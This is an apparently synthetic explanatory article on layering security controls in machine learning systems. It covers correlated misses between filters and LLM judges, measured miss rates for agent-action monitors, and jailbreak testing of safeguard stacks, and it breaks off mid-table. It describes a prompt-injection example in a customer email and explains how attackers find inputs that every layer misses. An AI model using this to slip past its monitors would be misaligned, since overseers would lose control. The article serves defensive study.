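# Defence in depth and simplicity in securing machine learning systems

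## Two rules of secure design, and the parts of a machine learning system

Defence in depth and economy of mechanism are two long-standing rules of security engineering. Defence in depth means placing several controls between an attacker and the harm, so that if one fails, the others can still prevent it. Economy of mechanism means keeping the protective part of a system small enough for people to understand and check. The rules conflict because every extra control is one more thing to check. The conflict is worse in machine learning systems, because they are hard to understand even before engineers add controls, and many of those controls are trained models too.

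### Defence in depth

The French and German armies of the First World War used "defence in depth" to describe a deep system of connected trench lines and strong points, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) history *Defense in Depth*. Those responsible for safety at the wartime plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, adopted the idea as "lines of defense", which ranged from sealed fuel rods to a backup for the backup shutdown system. In 1965 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission applied the term "defence in depth" to civilian reactors.

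*Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (Ross, Winstead and McEvilley, 2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines defence in depth as preventing or minimising loss by "employing multiple coordinated mechanisms". It adds that barriers should stand at several points along the chain of events that leads to the loss, that no single element should provide all the protection, and that successive barriers should differ in kind. Two copies of the same spam filter would not qualify, because both would miss the same messages. NIST's glossary entry, *defense-in-depth*, covers people and operations as well as technology, so an employee who approves refunds by hand can also count as a barrier.

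A *layer* is one such control, and an attack can succeed only if the control fails or the attacker gets past it. The layers that run together around one system form its *stack*.

An explicit definition is useful because even nuclear regulators have not always used or defined "defence in depth" consistently, according to the NRC's own history of the term, *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016). Ross and colleagues also note that several barriers help to keep one failure from becoming an unacceptable loss, but do not stop a failed part from setting off some other loss.

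### Economy of mechanism

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for mechanisms that control who may read or change stored information. The first is economy of mechanism: "Keep the design as simple and small as possible." This is good advice for any machine, but Saltzer and Schroeder give an additional reason to follow it when designing protection mechanisms. Normal use does not include attempts at unauthorized access, so it will not reveal errors that allow such access.

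Suppose a file server shows any file to anyone who types a stray character after the file's name. Ordinary users never type it, so the server runs for years without a complaint. Someone has to find the hole by reading the software line by line, and people can only do that well when there is not much to read. Saltzer and Schroeder had reason to expect such holes because, in penetration exercises on a large number of general-purpose systems, users had in every case been able to write programs that obtained information without authorisation.

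The same list contains a reason for adding parts. Under *separation of privilege*, a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs only one. Once separate people or programs hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the observation to R. Needham and give the examples of a bank's safe-deposit box and of a nuclear weapon that fires only when two people both give the correct command. A two-key lock also has more parts to inspect. The 1975 list therefore includes reasons both to add parts and to keep a design simple, and Saltzer and Schroeder did not claim to have reconciled them. They describe the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. If a design breaks one, the designers should check that they have dealt with the resulting trouble or that it does not matter.

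(Two keys and two layers are close relatives rather than the same thing. Both keys have to turn before anything happens, whereas a later layer may do its work after an attack has begun, by containing the damage.)

*Least privilege*, also on the list, means giving each program and user only the permissions the task needs. It limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. It therefore serves the aims of both rules, which is one reason it has lasted.

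The analogy compares reactor accidents with deliberate attacks on computers, and this difference affects everything built on it. The 1957 reactor study that NRC (2016) quotes in a public post described "some unfortunate sequence of failures" that nobody was trying to cause, and that would hurt nobody unless two further lines of defence also failed. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about people who try to cause failures, and they excluded any mechanism that prevents mistakes but that a user can deliberately bypass.

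### How the textbook list changed

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, compares the 1975 list with the eight principles in his own textbook, *Elementary Information Security*. The newer list includes defence in depth, as a call for "independent security layers" that an attacker must defeat one after another, but omits economy of mechanism. Smith counts economy of mechanism among three of the 1975 principles that no longer play a central part in practice, and writes that both commercial and free software have left it "far behind". His explanation is that companies stay in business by selling improvements, each improvement makes the product more complex, and "there's no real market for simplicity in modern computing".

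Smith drew his list mainly from curriculum standards and included only principles that reflected current practice. He shows that engineers had stopped building small mechanisms, but he does not offer, or claim to offer, evidence that small mechanisms had stopped being safer.

The 2008 curriculum guidelines of two large professional societies named design principles as an important topic and gave a single example, defence in depth. *Security Design Principles*, the longer version of Smith's article, also notes a NIST list of 33 principles, begun in 2001, in which number 16 is "Implement layered security". Saltzer, however, kept economy of mechanism in his 2009 textbook with Frans Kaashoek. The book also adds a new principle, "adopt sweeping simplifications", which Smith takes as an acknowledgement of how hopelessly complex systems had become.

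By 2022 an alphabetical NIST list of thirty principles, by Ross and colleagues, included both defence in depth and "reduced complexity". Their notes treat the conflict between the two as a series of trade-offs. Duplicate interfaces remove single points of failure, but each one adds exposure. Using different kinds of barriers makes them harder to defeat together, but it also makes the design more complex, and the drawbacks can outweigh the benefits.

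### Three meanings of "simple"

Part of the difficulty is that people use "simple" for at least three properties. A system may have few parts. It may have few interactions, so that changing one part doesn't affect most of the others. Or its behaviour may be checkable, meaning that a person or program can establish what it will do on every input that matters, by reading it, by proof or by trying every case.

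These come apart easily:

- A single language model that answers customers from a single prompt has few parts, and nobody can check what it will write in every case.
- A chain of twenty short programs, each reading one file and writing the next, has many parts and few interactions. Ross and colleagues recommend this sort of one-way order: if module A depends on module B, then B should not depend on A.
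- Three small programs that all read and write the same shared memory are few in number, but any one of them can corrupt what the other two rely on.
- A table of 500 permissions is long, and a short script can test every line of it.

Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 for keeping security mechanisms small so that reviewers could check them. Those mechanisms consisted of code or circuits that a patient reviewer could examine, and a shorter program was nearly always easier to review. With machine learning, a system can have fewer parts and still be harder to review. Suppose a company replaces forty hand-written filtering rules with one *guard model*, a separate trained model that classifies prompts or answers as allowed or forbidden. The system diagram becomes tidier, and the company may also catch more attacks. But reviewers could read the forty rules and cannot read the guard model, so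 the system has become less simple by Saltzer and Schroeder's standard.

### The parts of a deployed system

Consider a support assistant at an imaginary company. It reads customers' emails, looks up their records and sends replies.

When an email arrives, ordinary code called the *serving software* takes it from the inbox and builds a prompt. The prompt contains the company's standing instructions, the text of the email and any help pages found by a search. The model, a very large file of numbers fixed by training, converts the prompt into output text. If that output is formatted as a request for the lookup tool, the serving software runs the lookup and adds the customer's record to the next prompt. The model then produces a reply and a request for the email tool, and the serving software sends the message. Filters may check the incoming and outgoing text. A log records each step.

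Most agents in production have roughly this structure. Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, list a model, a planning and control loop, an interface for calling tools, memory, evaluation and safety layers, and a path for handing a case to a human. Attackers can also try to interfere well before any email arrives. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) divides development into data, infrastructure, model and application. *SAIF risk map components* contrasts this with traditional software, where static code determines the outcome. The *SAIF Risk Map* names fifteen risks, from data poisoning to "rogue actions". O'Reilly's *Security for Machine Learning*, a textbook chapter, adds insiders who manipulate the training data and malware hidden in third-party models. These risks determine where controls are usually placed.

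| Part | What an attacker may try | Controls that engineers usually add |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Planting examples that teach unwanted behaviour (data poisoning) | Records of where each item came from; screening |
| Model | Altering, swapping or copying the file | Signed files; access limits; training to refuse harmful requests |
| Serving software | Exploiting a bug or a tampered library | Updates; isolation; log-in checks |
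| Emails and retrieved documents | Hiding instructions in the text | Filters on incoming text; limits on who may edit the pages |
| Tools | Causing a lookup or a message that the company would not allow | Permissions; *rule layers* (fixed, hand-written rules); human approval; an *LLM judge* (a language model asked whether a proposed action is safe) |
| Filters | Rewording an attack until it passes | Retraining; a second filter |
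| Logs | Erasing entries or burying them | Protected storage; alerts |

*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), supports the record-keeping in the top row. It recommends tracking the provenance of data and assessing risk along the whole pipeline, from acquiring data to deploying the model. On the bottom row, Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that recording a break-in could replace preventing one, because a clever attacker can undo the record. Smith observes that logging has nonetheless become essential in every secure system.

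The hidden instructions in the fourth row are an example of *prompt injection*, in which someone places instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, and the model follows them. A customer's message to the support assistant might end with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to look up another customer and include that person's address in the reply. The model receives the company's instructions and the customer's message as a single stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates them. Google's *Focus on Agents* describes distinguishing trusted commands from the surrounding material as a primary security challenge for agents.

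Anyone can send that email. It arrives through one point of the system's *attack surface*, the set of all points where an attacker can send input to the system or alter it. For the support assistant, the attack surface includes the inbox, the help pages, the training data, the outside libraries and the accounts of the staff who maintain them. It also includes the filters, because they read the attacker's text too, and an attacker can target a control like any other program.

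The *trusted core*, which older writing calls the trusted computing base, is smaller. It consists of the parts that must work correctly for security to hold. Its size depends on how the company has assigned permissions. If the serving software can open every record in the database and looks up whichever one the model's output names, the model belongs to the trusted core, because a single bad output exposes another customer's data. If the database instead releases only the record of the customer who sent the email, the model can misbehave without exposing anyone else's record. The core then contains the database's check and whatever establishes who sent the email, which deserves some suspicion because sender addresses are easy to forge. Ross and colleagues advise keeping trusted elements as few as practicable, partly because they cost more to build and analyse, and partly because the interactions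 between trusted and untrusted parts are among the most important things to verify.

### Complexity before any control

The support assistant would be hard to check even without its filters and rules, for reasons that engineers described before language models were widely used.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) point out that people use machine learning in exactly the cases where they cannot express the behaviour they want in ordinary program logic. Reviewers therefore have no readable program to inspect, and often no full written specification to check the system against. Engineers test the system instead, but tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and attackers look for the others.

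Sculley and colleagues describe the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the typical values of one input to a model change, the model may give different weight to all its other inputs after retraining. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect, as can changing a learning setting, a threshold or the selection of the data. Splitting the work among several models is a partial remedy, but improving one model can make the combined result worse if its remaining errors coincide more often with the errors of the others.

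Sculley and colleagues estimate that a mature system may be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue", the code that carries data in and out of the model. People can read glue, but there is a lot of it, and old pieces stay in the system. The paper cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code started running again. It also warns of "undeclared consumers", other systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. In the running example, this might be a sales report built from the support assistant's log. Changing the log's format would break the report, and the people making the change would not know the report existed.

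All this came from experience inside one company, and Sculley and colleagues did not measure how often such problems occur. Researchers have continued to study the concern, however. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies and sorted their findings into 31 types of debt, many of which stay hidden and spread along tightly coupled pipelines. The number of types does not show how often any of them leads to a breach.

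Agents add a difficulty that the systems of 2015 mostly lacked. *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) contrasts them with ordinary software, whose defects are usually reproducible, and with predictive models, which are usually single components in fixed workflows. An agent runs in a loop, and each output affects what it reads and does next. Hydari and colleagues note that identical inputs can produce different plans and tool calls, so a reviewer who replays an earlier email may not see the same mistake again. The problem is worse when several agents depend on one another. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026) describes an agent so entangled with others that changing one component causes widespread failures.

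Safety measures can become entangled in the same way. Hydari and colleagues describe how teams add one local instruction after another to a prompt, such as "do not promise refunds", until nobody can edit it safely. They argue that some of these constraints belong in fixed checks outside the prompt. They also describe a dependency that the company does not control, because it rents the model and the vendor can update it. If the vendor updates the support assistant's model, for example, the replies might become longer and more chatty. Because staff tuned the outgoing filter on the old, terse replies, it might then block some harmless messages and pass some that it used to stop, although nobody at the company has changed it.

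## How the errors of several layers combine

The usual argument for adding layers starts from arithmetic. Suppose a filter has a *miss rate* of 10%, meaning it fails to stop 10% of attacks, and a company adds a second filter with the same miss rate. If the second filter does as well on the attacks that reach it as it does on attacks in general, it stops 90% of them, and 1% of all attacks get past both. A third such filter would reduce that to 0.1%.

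The share of attacks that every layer in a stack fails to stop is the stack's *joint miss rate*. For n layers with miss rates p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the calculation is:

joint miss rate = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This product rule is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that a layer is equally likely to miss an attack whether or not the previous layer missed it.

The rule also needs a separate set of miss rates for each kind of attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures. When a user types a malicious instruction directly, the model refuses 60% of the time, a filter on incoming text catches 70% and a filter on outgoing text catches 50%. The joint miss rate is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%. When the instruction is in a document that the system retrieves, the incoming filter rarely inspects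 it, and the model and that filter together miss 76%. A request for a file that the user has no right to read gets past the model and both filters every time, and only a permission check on the file stops it.

### Correlated misses

For two layers that examine the same input, there is an exact formula that does not assume independence. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write it as:

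joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is zero when the layers miss the same attacks as often as they would by chance, and the formula then reduces to the product rule. It is positive when they miss the same attacks more often than by chance, which is called *correlated failure*, and negative when they do so less often. The square root converts the correlation into a share of attacks.

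For two layers that each miss 10% of attacks, the square root is 0.09. With ρ at 0, the joint miss rate is 1%. With ρ at 0.4, it is 1% plus 3.6%, or 4.6%. With ρ at 1, the layers miss the same attacks, so the joint miss rate is 10% and the second layer stops no additional attacks.

A correlation of 0.4 therefore makes the joint miss rate more than four times what the product rule would give. The added layer misses 10% of all attacks but 46% of those that reach it, because these are the attacks the other layer has already failed to stop. It still more than halves the number of successful attacks, and Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that correlation reduces the benefit of stacking without removing it.

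The formula has two limits. First, it describes layers that work side by side on one input, but in a running system layers often work in sequence, and a layer that rewrites the prompt changes the next layer's input. Second, ρ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. If one layer misses 5% of attacks and another misses 50%, ρ cannot exceed 0.23, even if the weaker layer misses every attack that the stronger one misses. A low ρ between a strong layer and a weak one is therefore poor evidence that they fail independently.

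### Measurements on agent actions

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often such layers fail together when they check the actions an AI agent proposes, such as a command to delete a database. The test set contained 1,119 labelled actions, of which a layer should block 560, allow 379 and give a warning for 180. Yang calculated miss rates on the 560 actions that should be blocked.

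The stack had one rule layer and four LLM judges. The rule layer compared the text of each action with 174 hand-written patterns. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Yang assumed that an attacker had taken control of the agent, so the judges received the proposed action without any explanation of it. Each layer could allow the action, warn about it, block it or send it for human review.

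| Pair | Miss rates alone | Product of the two | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Opus alone missed 59 of the 560 actions. Haiku missed 29 of those 59, and the rule layer missed 7. Haiku has a lower individual miss rate than the rule layer, so choosing a partner for Opus by individual scores would favour Haiku, but that pair lets through about four times as many harmful actions as Opus with the rule layer. The counts for the two judges give a ρ of about 0.43, close to the 0.4 in the example above.

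### Multiplication-equivalent layers

To compare stacks whose layers have different miss rates, Yang converts each stack's joint miss rate into a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*. This is the number of independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, that would produce the same joint miss rate. The typical rate is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product.

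multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean miss rate)

Haiku and Opus each miss 10.5%, so their geometric mean is also 10.5%. The natural logarithm of their joint miss rate, 0.052, is about −2.96, and that of 0.105 is about −2.25. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.3, so the company's two judges provide as much protection as 1.3 independent judges would. The same calculation gives 2.06 for the rule layer and Opus. This is slightly above 2 because the two layers missed the same actions slightly less often than they would have by chance.

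The formula's lowest possible value is 1 when the layers' miss rates are equal, and higher when they differ. For example, if one layer misses 1% of attacks, another misses 50%, and the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one misses, the joint miss rate is 1%, yet the formula gives 1.74. Yang therefore reports this minimum next to every result.

The results also depend on how one counts requests for human review. The figures so far count them as catches because the action did not run, but under Yang's strict definition only a block counts. The difference matters most for GPT-5.5, which asked for review on 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if somebody reviews those actions and stops them, and 9.8% if nobody does. Counting requests for review as catches reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in favour of the layer that deferred to humans.

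Under the strict definition, any two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, with floors of 1.02 to 1.17. The rule layer with any one judge was equivalent to between 1.86 and 2.09 layers, with floors of 1.01 to 1.09. All four judges together were equivalent to only 1.65 layers.

Using judges from different companies made little difference. Pairs of Claude judges were worth 1.22 to 1.32 layers, and pairs that combined GPT-5.5 with a Claude model were worth 1.34 to 1.44. Yang is cautious about the gap because nobody recorded which version of GPT-5.5 produced the answers. A judge from DeepSeek, which did have full records, was tested on two of the three sets of actions. Its pairs with the other four judges were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers. Yang concludes that the well-documented data show no advantage from using different companies.

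Researchers have found similar overlaps in the errors of LLM judges that grade text. They usually measure them in *effective votes*, calculated as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. The number of effective votes cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, so a panel with an average correlation of 0.36 cannot rise above 2.8, however many judges are added.

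That 0.36 comes from *SynthAVE* (2026), where 21 judge configurations for labelling shop products were worth about 2.6 effective votes. The same measurements give some support for changing vendor, because the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 effective votes, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Effective votes and multiplication-equivalent layers are different quantities, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Both kinds of evidence suggest that a new vendor's judge may help somewhat but will still share many errors with the old one.

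### What a better layer adds to a stack

Because layers overlap, a layer's own score can be a poor guide to its value. Yang tested this by counting *new coverage*, the attacks that an added layer stops and the existing stack lets through. Four different three-judge stacks can be made from the four judges, and Yang added up the extra harmful actions that another layer would stop in each.

Under the strict definition, the rule layer added 86 catches and the remaining judge added 22, although their individual miss rates were similar (the rule layer's was 13.9%). Even a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 85.7% of harmful actions on its own, caught nine more.

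Yang then added a pack of rules for attacks on cloud services to the rule layer. The layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, which would have given an engineer who tested it alone good reason to install the pack. But the pack added no new coverage to the three-judge stacks, which missed exactly the same actions as before, because the judges were already catching nearly everything that the new rules caught.

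This result comes from one rule pack, which changed the verdict on fewer than 20 harmful actions, nearly all from one set. Yang warns against concluding that extra rules are always redundant. But this one counterexample shows that improving a layer's individual score does not guarantee a better stack.

### How far these results extend

The most important limit is that no attacker adapted to the defences. The test actions were written in advance, and nobody rewrote the ones that failed until they succeeded. An attacker who knows the 174 patterns can write a harmful command that matches none of them and include text meant to mislead the judge. Yang says that a value near 2 does not protect against an attacker who searches for actions that both layers miss. Tests in which attackers target a whole stack provide a separate kind of evidence.

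Yang also did not establish that the rule layer and the judges fail independently. Before collecting the final set of judge verdicts, Yang set limits on how much association would still count as independence, and the results did not meet them. In most cases, the uncertainty was too wide because there were so few joint misses. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, for example, the data were compatible with anything from a negative association to a strong positive one. Yang concludes only that the tests detected no correlation.

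The rule layer's miss rate depended heavily on the source of the actions. They came from three sets:

- On the 129 harmful actions in the set that developers had used to tune the rules, the rule layer missed 6.2%.
- On the 344 in another set it missed 6.1%, but the developers had added rules after seeing some of its failures there.
- On the 87 in a set about cloud services, software pipelines and similar subjects, which the standard rules did not target, it missed 52.9%.

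A layer can therefore fail independently of its partner and still be of little use. If it misses about half of the attacks that its partner misses, that half still succeeds. The evidence for the difference between rule pairs and judge pairs was also weaker in the cloud set, where the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

All three sets came from Yang's own project, which also produced the rule layer. As an outside check, Yang ran the rule layer and three judges on 598 risky code snippets that another team had published, and every layer missed most of them. The rule layer's pairs still had less overlap in their errors than the judge pairs, but they were only about halfway between total overlap and independence, and much of their overlap came from cases that were hard for every layer.

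The difference between the two kinds of pair persisted when the judges changed. During the main collection, the vendor's service had answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for one version of Opus with another version, often with no notice except a field in the log. Yang repeated the collection with fixed versions. Individual miss rates changed considerably, but judge pairs still came to 1.20 to 1.37 layers and rule pairs to 1.88 to 2.18 under the strict definition.

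### Why separately built parts fail together

Engineers faced this problem in ordinary software decades before LLM judges existed. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them in parallel and takes the majority answer. This method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a direct test of that condition. Students at two American universities, instructed not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and checked the answers against a carefully tested reference program.

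Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But in 1,255 of the million tests, two or more programs failed together. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

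Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from different universities failed together. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

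The experiment covered one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines and mostly inexperienced programmers. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed the work. They thought the method might still be useful, and had originally concluded only that engineers should not calculate its reliability by assuming independence. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, found in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify this assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

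Researchers have since repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used 23 models to produce 48 programs for the same missile problem, and again found many failures in common. Nogueira and colleagues tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Taking the majority answer of five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently.

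### Difficulty and shared causes

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the mathematics of these software experiments to intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of attack. They note that writers use "independent" in several senses. Independent teams may build independent programs in the hope that the programs will fail independently. Only independent failure has a formal statistical definition, and independence in the other senses does not guarantee it.

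Their explanation is that some attacks are harder to detect than others. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that detector A misses a particular attack x, and θ_B(x) the probability that detector B misses it. Averaged over all the attacks that arrive, these probabilities give the ordinary miss rates Q_A and Q_B. Littlewood and Strigini assume that for any one attack the detectors' misses are independent. The joint miss rate is then:

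Q_A × Q_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. In this model, it equals the second term in Alotaibi and Ahmed's formula. Littlewood and Strigini also give a reason why it is so often positive.

Suppose, for example, that 90% of attacks are easy and each of two detectors misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each detector misses 60% of those. Each detector's overall miss rate is then 10.5%, the same as Haiku's and Opus's. Their joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.6², or 3.8%, which is more than three times the product of their overall rates, 1.1%. The detectors share no code and don't influence each other, but they fail together more often because both are bad at the same hard attacks.

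The 3.8% figure assumes that most attacks are easy to detect, but the attacker chooses which attacks to send. An attacker who learns which ones are hard to detect and sends only those gets past both detectors 36% of the time.

Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probabilities for security against people who object that attackers act deliberately. They argue that a system's owner still does not know which new attack will come next or whether it will succeed, and that probability is the right way to describe that uncertainty. They accept that deliberate behaviour changes the pattern of attacks. Intruders who find a hole may use it intensively until somebody closes it, and an average from before the discovery will then be far too optimistic.

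Besides difficulty, layers may share other causes of failure. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find web addresses. Having to guess a separate password for each server multiplies an intruder's work. But if all 13 run software with the same back door, breaking into the last takes hardly more effort than breaking into the first. Darapaneni and colleagues describe similar cases in AI systems. A judge built on the same model as the assistant may be vulnerable to the same trick, and filters on incoming and outgoing text may both fail to interpret an Indian language written in Latin letters.

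It is hard to tell how much of the overlap between LLM judges' errors comes from difficulty and how much from something the models share. Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty range from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on how he measured difficulty and counted reviews. He also checked whether disguised commands, such as encoded ones, were fooling pairs of judges. Two judges missed the disguised commands together less often than the plain ones, although this rests on very few cases. Yang does not claim to know what causes the rest of the overlap.

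Designers can act without settling that question. Littlewood and Strigini describe three increasingly ambitious approaches. *Separation* keeps the layers from sharing influences, for instance by running two detectors on different machines. *Forced diversity* makes the layers work in different ways, for instance by pairing a list of patterns with a language model. *Tailored diversity* makes each layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others. Yang's cloud rules worked differently from the judges, but nobody had written them to address the judges' particular failures, which helps to explain why they added nothing.

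Tailoring requires more detailed measurements than most tests provide. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring miss rates by category of attack, because two detectors with good averages may be weak against the same category, so the two best detectors in a ranking are not necessarily the best pair. If a detector's chance of missing an attack is about the same for every attack in a category, engineers can multiply the two miss rates within that category and then take a weighted average over the categories. Darapaneni and colleagues' separate calculations follow this reasoning, which is more defensible than multiplying two overall averages.

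### False alarms combine the other way

An attack succeeds only if every layer misses it, but a legitimate request fails if any single layer blocks it. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of legitimate requests that a layer or stack blocks or refuses. If the layers' false alarms are independent and their rates are f₁, f₂ and so on up to fₙ, the rate for the whole stack is:

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

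Each bracket is the share of legitimate requests that one layer lets through, and the product of the brackets is the share that gets through every layer. Two filters that wrongly block 2% and 3% of legitimate requests would together block 4.9%. Darapaneni and colleagues get the same total for the incoming and outgoing filters in their invented system.

Even a small false-alarm rate can matter a great deal when attacks are rare. For example, a service might receive a million requests, 100 of them attacks. In this example, each layer misses 10% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests, and all errors are independent.

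| Layers | Attacks stopped, out of 100 | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 99.9 | 29,698 | 0.3% |

With one layer, fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests is an attack. A second layer stops nine more attacks and blocks almost 9,900 more legitimate requests, about 1,100 for each attack. A third layer stops, on average, less than one more attack and blocks nearly as many additional legitimate requests as the second. These figures assume that the layers miss attacks independently. If the first two layers' misses overlap as much as those of Haiku and Opus, the second layer stops only about five more attacks and blocks about 1,900 legitimate requests for each one.

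The false-alarm rates in Yang's tests were mostly higher than 1%. Of the 379 actions that a layer should have allowed, Haiku failed to allow 18, Opus 16 and Sonnet 4. Opus's rate of 4.2% would mean about 42,000 blocked requests in the example. Some of Yang's harmless actions were deliberately difficult, however, so ordinary traffic might produce fewer false alarms. The rates were also unstable. Two collections recorded as using the same version of Sonnet had 6 and 76 false alarms.

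Correlation between layers is helpful for false alarms, though it is harmful for misses. If two layers wrongly block the same requests, they affect fewer people than if they block different ones. On 246 harmless actions, the rule layer and the DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms, 6 of them on the same actions. Together they wrongly flagged 28 actions, compared with about 33 if their errors had been independent.

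A company could instead block a request only when both layers flag it. In the example, that would reduce the number of legitimate requests blocked from 19,898 to about 100, but the two layers would stop only 81 of the 100 attacks, fewer than one layer would stop alone. The better arrangement depends on how much harm a missed attack does compared with a wrongly blocked request.

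## What a stack of safeguards does when it is tested as a whole

Researchers measure most miss rates by testing each layer alone. These tests are a poor guide to how the whole stack performs, because attackers adapt to the defences they face. A prompt that gets past one filter may fail against a second, but the attacker may find another that gets past both. Separate tests also leave out the effect of one layer rewriting another's input.

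Researchers have mostly studied this problem with *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to make a model answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. They usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. This differs slightly from a miss rate, because the model may still refuse a prompt that every layer let through.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

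Alotaibi and Ahmed, who supplied the formula for correlated misses, separate three things that people may mean when they say that two layers fail together:

- *Shared vulnerability*: the same harmful requests can get past each layer when the attacker may write a different prompt for each one.
- *Shared misses*: the layers fail on the same prompt. The correlation formula applies to this quantity.
- *Whole-stack success*: the attacker gets harmful answers from the complete system, with every layer running.

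Suppose a chatbot has one filter that blocks odd-looking text and another that blocks dangerous topics. An attacker who works on the filters separately gets the same forbidden instructions past each one with a different prompt. The filters share a vulnerability, but each might still block the prompt that got past the other. To find out whether some other prompt gets past both, someone has to attack both at once.

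Testing each defence against attacks designed for it is good practice for a single layer, but it measures only shared vulnerability. Yang's comparison of rules and LLM judges measured shared misses on a fixed set of actions. Neither shared vulnerability nor shared misses determines whole-stack success, which matters most to a system's owner.

### Seven layers around two models

Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled seven layers around Vicuna-7B, a model that refuses few requests, and then repeated the work with Llama-2-7B-chat, which refuses many. They tested each layer with 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, using an automated attack that adapted its prompts to that layer. They ran the attack three times with different random starting points, for a total of 300 attempts per layer. A language model graded the answers.

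The layers were:

- a *likelihood filter*, which blocks text that the model finds improbable
- an *anomaly filter*, which blocks text containing unusual fragments
- two *probes*, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, one early in the network and one in the middle
- a guard model, which checks both the prompt and the answer
- a *priming prompt*, a standing instruction that encourages the model to refuse
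- an *aggregator*, which gives the model four copies of the prompt with some characters changed, sorts the answers into refusals and non-refusals, and returns one from the larger group.

The table shows the results for Vicuna with one layer at a time.

| Layer | Success of first attack | Success of second attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
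| Aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
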